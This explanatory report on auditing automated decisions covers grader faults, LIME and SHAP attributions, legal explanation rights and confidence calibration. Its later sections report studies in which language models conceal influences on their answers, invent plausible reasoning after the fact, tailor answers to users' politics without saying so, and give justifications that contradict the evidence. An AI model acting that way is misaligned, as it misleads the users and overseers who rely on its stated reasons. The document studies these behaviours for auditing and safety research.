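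Both companies tested their own products with automated graders, which can themselves have a political slant. Anthropic also used GPT-5 as a grader to check for this. A more basic limit is that a model can be even-handed without being accurate. It would do well on even-handedness if it wrote equally persuasive essays for a true claim and a false one. Refusing both requests would also be even-handed, so both companies measured refusals separately.

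### Faults in the audit's own code

All these tests depend on software that edits the inputs and reads the answers, and errors in that software can look like findings about the model. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented the faults in their own tests of two small models on five safety benchmarks.

One program extracted answers by searching the text for an expected pattern. For one model and benchmark, it extracted only 44% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong. Small changes to a question altered how the model phrased its reply, so the model's apparent sensitivity to those changes was partly due to failed extraction. In a hiring audit, the same fault could create a racial gap in the results if a model wrote longer replies about one group.

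On two benchmarks, the model always received the original, unedited question because a program changed the answer labels in one file while the scoring code built its prompts from another. A paired test with this fault would find no bias in any model. In another test, the code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness when it meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.

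Vohra and Ravikiran found a design fault in one of their own tests. When they reworded the hiring instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. But their schedule had given the Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01.

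An auditor can catch most of these faults by saving the exact text sent to the model, reading a sample of raw answers, and checking that every name appears equally often with every application. Li and colleagues suggest withholding results if the software can read less than 95% of the answers. The auditor can also plant a known gap, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to test whether the analysis finds it. The auditor should repeat these checks after every repair, because Li and colleagues introduced one of their bugs while fixing another. The new bug made the measured effect of rewording a question exactly zero, and they noticed only when they looked at the individual scores.

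## Whether an explanation of a score is true

Suppose the lender writes to an applicant, "We refused your application mainly because of your existing debts." An auditor can check whether the lender sends such a reason to everyone it refuses. The auditor can also check whether the reason is faithful, meaning that existing debts raised this applicant's score more than anything else did, and whether it is specific enough to contest. "Existing debts" is too vague to contest, but an applicant who learns that the lender counted $30,000 of debt can reply that they repaid half of it in March.

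An auditor can check that people are given reasons by reading a sample of letters, but checking that those reasons actually produced the score is much harder. When a model is complex, the reasons normally come from a second program, which can be wrong about how the model reached the score.

### How software explains a score

Some models need no second program to explain their scores. If a lender adds two points for each late payment and one point for each $1,000 of income below $100,000, anyone can work out where a score came from.

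For models that nobody can read this way, the most common explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the score. One of the two best-known methods, LIME, comes from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, which Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Transparency and Interpretability*, reproduce for their students. LIME makes many altered copies of one application and runs them all through the model. It then looks for a simple weighted sum that gives similar scores, paying most attention to the copies that closely resemble the original. In its basic form it picks the weights w that minimise

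Σ closeness(z) × [f(z) − w·z]²,

where z is an altered copy and f(z) is the model's score for it. The inputs with the largest weights are the explanation. Since the sum only has to work near this one application, an input can matter a lot in one applicant's explanation and hardly at all in the next.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the other method, SHAP, in 2017. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B.

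| Inputs the model has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| A only | 30 |
| B only | 40 |
| Both | 70 |

Adding A first raises the score by 10 points, and adding it after B raises the score by 30. A's share is the average, 20 points. Adding B raises the score by 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 20 to 70. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

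It is hard to calculate a score with an input missing, because most models require a number for every input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several ways to fill the gap, such as using a fixed reference value or values from other people's records, and these can give different explanations. For example, an applicant to the lender with the points system above might have an income of $40,000 and eight late payments.

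| | Income | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | $40,000 | 8 | 76 |
| Average applicant | $60,000 | 3 | 46 |
| Average narrowly approved applicant | $48,000 | 2 | 56 |

Compared with the average applicant, income added 20 points and late payments added 10. Compared with people whom the lender narrowly approved, income added 8 and late payments added 12. The main reason for the refusal changes from income to late payments, even though the model is completely readable and both calculations are correct. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the applicant was compared with.

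Another kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result: "We would have approved you if you had had three fewer late payments." An auditor can check this by submitting the application with that change. A true explanation can still be unhelpful, because many changes might have reversed the decision, and the one given may be something the applicant can't change.

### Removing the inputs that the explanation names

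If an explanation is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the score a lot. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested this on small language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The inputs were the words of short texts, including invented emergency-room notes. Removing the words ranked highest by SHAP, an explanation method, lowered the probability of the original answer by 48 to 60 percentage points, averaged over removals of 1% to 50% of the text.

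Removing one word at a time works much less well. One note described a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech. Any single symptom was enough for the model to classify the case as an emergency, so deleting one word always changed the probability by less than a percentage point. The one-word method ranked "glasses" and "insistence" among the five most important words. SHAP, which removes words in combination, ranked "slurred", "ambulance" and "sudden" highest.

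Yet across the notes for one model, 55% of the one-word method's top words matched the clinical signs that Delaunay had planted, compared with 48% of SHAP's. An explanation may match what a doctor would expect and still be a poor account of what the model did.

The removal test can be unreliable because a note with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may not show how it handles normal cases. An auditor with the training data can instead retrain the model without the named inputs and measure how much accuracy it loses. But the retrained model is a different model, and it may make up the loss by using related inputs.

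Delaunay also measured how well SHAP's weighted sums fitted the models' outputs. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the typical sum accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the outputs. The ranking of words can still be useful when the fit is that poor, but the sum is a poor summary of how the model works. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that software report the fit with the explanation, and an auditor can ask for it.

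### Scrambling the model and repeating the run

Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. The explanations should then change completely, since nothing the model learned remains. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this on image-recognition networks, using methods meant to highlight the pixels that led to an answer. Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still highlighted much the same pixels after the researchers randomized the network's later layers. They were largely tracing the outlines of objects in the picture. Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it shows only that the explanations depend in some way on the learned weights.

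An auditor can also run the same explanation twice, because LIME and the usual versions of SHAP rely on random samples and can give a different answer when nothing else has changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs on one unchanged model. In the same experiment, grouping one numerical input into bands, as a lender might do with income, changed the model's decision in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases it changed SHAP's points substantially while the decision stayed the same. The order of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three were always the same, so it seems safer to tell applicants which inputs mattered most than to give them exact points.

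Retraining causes bigger changes. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated a lender that used five related income figures, including salary and bonus. They trained 25 models that differed only through randomness in training, and used SHAP to explain why each had refused the same people. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on the model.

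Caraker and colleagues proved that rankings of inputs by importance are unavoidably unstable when the inputs carry much the same information and matter about equally. If salary and bonus are equally useful, training will sometimes produce a model that relies more on salary and sometimes an equally good one that relies more on bonus. A ranking that is faithful to each model and always puts one input above the other has to reverse between them. Both conditions are necessary. In real data from Lending Club, a US lender, several pairs of inputs overlapped, but one input in each pair clearly mattered more, and no rankings were unstable.

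They recommend averaging the explanations of at least 25 models and reporting ties. In the simulation, this made every applicant's main reason stable. But the lender uses one model to refuse people, and if that model relied on bonus, the applicant can't learn that from an average over 24 others. Averaging is more useful for describing the lender's system in general, or for warning that salary and bonus are interchangeable. When an explanation changes after retraining, each version may have been true of the model it described.

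### Models whose reasons are known

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to use it on a model whose workings the tester already knows. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on small neural networks built by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. All the methods did well when the network just added up its inputs. They did worse when one input cancelled the effect of another, as when a normal temperature is reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug for fever. On that network, two programs that estimate Shapley values had average squared errors of 0.47 and 0.06.

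The exercise also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. Its version of a method called DeepLIFT gave large shares of credit to inputs that had no effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues fixed the error by correcting a normalisation step.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* includes a test with planted rules. Delaunay told the models to classify a medical note as urgent if it contained a code word such as "saffron", then checked whether the explanation methods identified the word. Every method nearly always identified a single code word. When either of two words was enough, 74% of the words LIME ranked highest were the right ones, and with three alternatives the share fell to 49%. For the Shapley methods, it stayed between 97% and 99%.

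Even correct Shapley values can fail to show an applicant what would change a decision. Suppose one lender refuses anyone with high debts or a short job history, and another refuses only people with both. If a refusal counts as 100 and an approval as 0, the Shapley values for an applicant with both problems are 50 for each problem at both lenders. Yet paying off the debts would get the applicant approved by the second lender but not the first. A statement of what would have changed the result would show this difference.

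Testers can also remove an input from a model and check whether explanations of its predictions still cite that input. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this with the most important input, such as glucose in a model that predicts diabetes. Language models write the explanations, and one that has learned some medicine may still cite glucose, which the diabetes model can no longer use.

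### How often methods disagree

When nobody knows the true reasons for a score, comparing explanation methods at least shows how much the explanation depends on the method chosen. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on the same predictions.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| COMPAS records, 7 inputs | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants |
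| News articles | For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were the same word in the same place |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Two methods that trace the network's internal calculations had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they often met such disagreements at work.

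Methods can also mostly agree on which inputs matter but disagree on which matters most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk model for which LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten inputs over the whole dataset. LIME ranked home ownership first, but SHAP ranked it eleventh. If a lender's letters to applicants gave only the main reason, the choice between LIME and SHAP would affect which reason applicants were given.

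Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct, since they may answer different questions. The two references in the income example do answer different questions, but the errors on hand-built networks were still errors, because the right answer was known. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a controlled comparison of methods on tables of data, found that none did best in every setting. An auditor should therefore insist that a company choose its method and reference in advance and use them for everyone, so that it can't pick the most convenient reason afterwards.

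The auditor can answer some questions without attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how the model will behave when an input changes. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, to find out whether a higher income would have helped, the auditor can raise the income and run the model again.

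### Checking a company's explanations from outside

All of these tests need at least the ability to run the model many times, but a refused applicant has only one decision and one explanation. A company can also give misleading explanations on purpose, so the applicant would like some way to check.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a user can't tell from a single explanation whether it is true. They compare a company that lies about its reasons to a bouncer who turns someone away for their skin colour and blames their shoes. The person can confirm that they are wearing those shoes and that they didn't get in. But they can't tell whether the bouncer turns away everyone in such shoes, as the explanation implies. The proof assumes that the user sees only the decision and the explanation, and can check that both fit their own case.

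With more than one query, the user can run paired tests, looking for two people who match on every detail the company admits to using but get different decisions. One such pair proves that something else affected the outcome, but finding it may take a long time. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 models on German credit records and swapped four sensitive details between applicants. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they swapped all four, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and marital status. If a share p of pairs get different decisions, the chance of finding none in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Getting that below 1% takes about 107 pairs at the higher rate and 1,700 at the lower one. Le Merrer and Trédan give larger figures, 160 and 2,555. A company could prevent a user from testing this many pairs by limiting how many queries each user can make.

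Applicants could pool their letters instead. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many letters they would need. In their setting, the auditor has the decision and explanation for each person in a random sample, and can't submit invented cases. Each explanation is a simple rule plus the region of similar people it applies to. An explanation is bad if its rule gives the wrong decision for too many people in its region, and the auditor wants to know what share of the explanations are bad.

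To test a rule, the auditor needs other people whom the rule covers. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population covered by the narrowest rule. A modest sample may be enough if every rule covers at least a tenth of applicants, but the auditor needs millions of cases if a rule covers only one in a million.

Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example with d inputs in which every weighted-sum explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. Regions may be larger in real data, and they think some rule-based explanations of small tables can be audited. Their theorems don't cover SHAP, because a Shapley value doesn't come with a region or a rule.

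These limits come from the auditor's access, so more access can remove them. An auditor who may submit invented applications can create as many as needed inside one region. One who also has the model and the explanation software can rerun both and check whether the results match the letters. Explanations may also reduce the work in other parts of an audit. *XAudit* (2022) found that they greatly reduced the number of queries an auditor needed on average, but not in the worst case. It left open what happens when the explanations are approximate or wrong.

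### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that companies should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation can't match the original model in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing that it is wrong.

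She also disputed that readable models are less accurate when the data is a table of meaningful inputs. Her example was a few lines of rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model where a readable one does as well. Her milder alternative was to require anyone selling an opaque model to report how accurate the readable ones are.

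Complex models do have a clear advantage with photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. A model with a simple form can also be hard to follow because, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted, nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds of inputs. Rules can also be readable but bad. Those in Rudin's example treat young men more harshly than young women, and they predict arrest, which partly reflects policing. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that knowing exactly which rule a model applied doesn't tell people whether the rule is justified, and that to judge this they may need a record of why the developers chose it.

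None of these replies justifies using an opaque model for the lender's table of incomes and debts. If a readable model does as well on the same test cases, most of the problems in this section disappear, because the reasons it gives are the ones it actually used. Retraining might still change whether salary or bonus is given as the reason, but each letter would correctly describe the model that made the decision. Rudin's milder proposal also adds little work, since a competent audit already compares the system with something simple.

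### What courts and regulators accept

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what counts as an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated them a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

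The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. An auditor can check this kind of explanation most easily.

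If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This could give an official the access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider necessary. The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, though in 2023 the Court had ruled that a credit score can count as one if the lender draws strongly on it. (The EU AI Act has its own provision on explanations, and a later section covers the Act.)

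US law requires less detail. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons, and under Regulation B, which implements the act, failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as one. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can be enough to give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how much longer would have helped.

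In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons for denying credit. It added that lenders who use software to approximate a model's reasons must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but its April 2026 rule on disparate impact could not abolish the duty to give specific reasons, because that duty is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

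The commentary also allows a lender to find the reasons in more than one way, such as by looking for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with those who barely passed. For the applicant with eight late payments, the top reason is income under the first comparison and late payments under the second. A lender that scores only two factors would probably list both, but if there are several hundred, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons the applicant learns, because the commentary says that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

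## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

If the lender replaces its scoring software with a language model, it no longer needs a second program to produce reasons, because the model writes them itself in fluent sentences that fit the application. Many researchers treat such text as an explanation of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used "chain of thought" (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and estimated that almost 25% of them treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the figure was 38%.

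But a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. It makes a huge number of calculations to choose each word, and the text contains no record of them. When someone asks the model why it refused an applicant, it generates words that fit the question and the conversation so far, and these may or may not match the calculations behind the refusal. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the researchers could see from the calculations, but not from the text, that the model had started from an answer it was given and made up plausible reasoning to support it.

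### Reasons written before and after the answer

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer only if it comes before the answer, because the model generates text using what it has already written. Even then, the reasoning doesn't always influence the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

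Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written steps affect its answer. They took correct solutions, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, the mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of school maths problems, 22.3% of general knowledge questions and 40.9% of harder reasoning problems. The kind of mistake differed between the three sets, but when the same kind was used, a changed number, it still led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in difficult arithmetic as in school maths. On easy problems, the model usually got the right answer despite the altered step.

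### The added-cue test

The basic test of a model's stated reasons is to add an influence to the input and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Suppose an auditor runs 200 loan applications through the lender's model, then runs them again with an added line that should not matter, such as "The branch manager expects us to refuse this one." In 40 cases the recommendation changes to refusal, and 10 of those 40 explanations mention the manager, a disclosure rate of 25%. The auditor excludes the other 160 applications because the line didn't change their recommendations, so there was no influence to disclose. With only 40 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

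Some of the 40 recommendations might have changed anyway, because a model's answers and explanations both vary between runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The auditor should therefore add the line only to applications that got the same recommendation on several earlier runs. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by taking open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly and adding cues that suggest wrong answers. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to arrive at the suggested answer by guessing.

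A low rate is strong evidence that explanations leave things out. The experiment showed that the line changed those 40 recommendations, so 30 of the explanations omitted something that decided the outcome, even if they otherwise sound sensible.

A high rate is much weaker evidence of honesty. It shows that the model mentions one conspicuous sentence, but the model may still say nothing about an applicant's name or neighbourhood, just as the models in Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiments never mentioned race or gender. Developers can also train a model to do well on this test without making it more open in general. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that raised results by 35 percentage points on planted cues but by only 2 on more general questions.

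### Results from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman introduced the test in 2023. They used cues such as attributing an answer to an authority or putting the correct answers in a pattern of positions. These cues regularly changed models' answers to a set of hard reasoning problems, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the cues.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the test, using six kinds of cue, to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't take long reasoning as evidence that a model has stated its real reasons.

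Young then tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions, with the same six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning mentioned the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and also depended on the kind of cue.

| What the cue told the model | Share of changed answers whose reasoning mentioned it |
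|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These higher figures don't show that models became more honest after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's likely explanations are blunter cues, a possible change in the model, and a looser standard for what counted as a mention. The figures also depend on the judge. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which read the reasoning and decided whether it acknowledged the cue. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods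 gave 68.3% and 98.9%. An auditor should therefore compare models only on the same cues with the same judge, and check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

Users often see only the model's final answer, which mentions the cue less often than the reasoning before it. Young's keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a model changed its answer. The cue was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. If the lender copies the model's final answer into its letters, an auditor who reads only the letters will miss most of what the reasoning reveals.

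*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that the source of a cue also matters. The study tested whether 15 open-weight models tailored their answers to the user's views, and whether their reasoning stated a decision to do so. One question was about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue about the user's politics was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails. It was either a plain summary of the user's politics or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

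All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The researchers then told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. This narrowed the difference in unstated tailoring for seven models but widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models left more of their tailoring to users' messages unstated. A lender's model would probably take much of its information from attached documents, so an auditor should plant cues there as well as in the prompt.

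### Incomplete reasons and necessary reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention the cue. They then replaced the reasoning in those explanations with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so the model had been relying on reasoning that didn't mention the cue. They also repeated the questions. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Repetition hardly helped when the cue was a data tag or a pattern of black squares.

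This shows that an explanation can leave out the cue and still describe part of what happened. But a refused applicant gets only one explanation, and if it omits the factor that changed the decision, the applicant can't contest that factor, whether the explanation counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Another objection is that most of these cues are too easy. A model can follow a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the opinion. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues took several steps to decode, such as one that gave the answer as the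 length of a phrase plus 4,002. METR first measured whether each model could decode a clue without writing anything down. In 21,272 runs where the model could not, METR found only three in which the reasoning may have left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

That standard is generous, because a model could meet it by working through the clue's arithmetic while claiming that the numbers came from a dream. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them.

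A model's reasoning can reveal a lot about influences the model doesn't disclose. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the solver had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine solutions. Gema and colleagues had much less success detecting the subtler preferences they studied. GPT-5.6-Luna read the whole exchange and identified tailored answers with an AUC of 71% to 73%. Having the reasoning as well as the answer added at most 2 points.

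METR's argument is therefore more reassuring about calculations than about bias. If the lender's model has to work out an applicant's debts as a share of income over several accounts, the steps will probably appear in its reasoning, and an auditor can check them. But the model can mark someone down for their name without working through any steps, so that bias may not appear in the reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, it may also use processes that it never puts into words.

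### Reasons that contradict the decision

A reader can spot some false reasons without an experiment, because they conflict with the decision or the application. Roy and colleagues looked for such conflicts in their hiring study. They compared each model's ordinary assessment of a résumé with its assessment after someone without authority asked for a different outcome.

The decision reversed in 93 comparisons, and the justification had a new fault in all 93. Some justifications included a claim, unsupported by the résumé, that the candidate met a requirement. Another gave reasons for shortlisting a candidate the model had just rejected. A new fault appeared in only 8 (0.4%) of the 2,098 comparisons where the decision stayed the same.

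Roy and colleagues conclude that decisions and justifications often diverge, but their counts support this only for reversed decisions. Some conflict was almost inevitable in those cases because the résumé still supported the original decision. An accurate record would have given somebody's request as the reason for the change.

The 0.4% also excludes faults present from the start. When the researchers removed required qualifications from résumés and asked the models to fill in a checklist, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected 87%. An employer can find such errors by comparing a sample of checklists with the résumés. Even if a checklist matches the résumé, the model may have based its decision on something else.

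### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect the added-cue test to become less informative as models improve and the cues stop changing their answers. They prefer to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model says a patient probably has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. A reader who believes this explanation should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms, and the researchers can check that prediction by giving the model that case.

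They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as health, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in no more than two details. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, first without the explanation of the first answer and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

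gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. In the questions about income, though, differences in sex, race or age had no effect on how often explanations misled, while a difference in education made them about 1.4 times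 as likely to mislead. Mayne and colleagues think most misleading explanations arise because complicated judgments are hard to describe, not from hiding bias.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found, using answers from GPT-4, that explanations also help people make these predictions. In tests with model judges, justifications written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it, even though they can't have influenced the answer. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without having helped produce it, and how convincing it sounds is a poor indication of whether it does either. An earlier study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), found no correlation between how plausible explanations were and how well they helped people predict a model's behaviour.

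Researchers disagree about whether models know anything about themselves that outsiders don't. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The two models predicted each model's answers equally well. The studies' tasks and models differed enough that both results could be right.

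### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for influences that its written reasoning leaves out. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin applied simple classifiers to a model's activations from before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a planted cue, and they did so as well as a language model that had read all of the reasoning. Classifiers applied to the activations after the reasoning did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate a model's internal state into words at each step of its reasoning, then train a classifier on the results to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

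Causes that nobody planted are harder to find. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after they changed two labels in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversations and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

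Editing the prompt and rerunning the model gave a direct answer, and a complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. The lender's auditor can check a stated reason, such as high debts, the same way, by lowering the debts in the prompt, running each version 30 times, and comparing how often the model recommends refusal.

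## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A system that gives true reasons can still be overconfident, so an auditor also compares the confidence it stated with how often it turned out to be right. The system is calibrated if the two agree at every level of confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this definition to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who wrote about weather forecasters in 1982. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time, and the same goes for every other figure. For a score that gives the chance of default,

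P(default | score = t) = t, for every t.

A forecaster can meet this standard and still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Wet and dry days get the same figure, so the forecasts are no better than chance at ranking wet days above dry ones (an AUC of 50%).

The opposite combination also occurs. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model then worked on them until 1 September. The table covers the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open when the model gave its probabilities.

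| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

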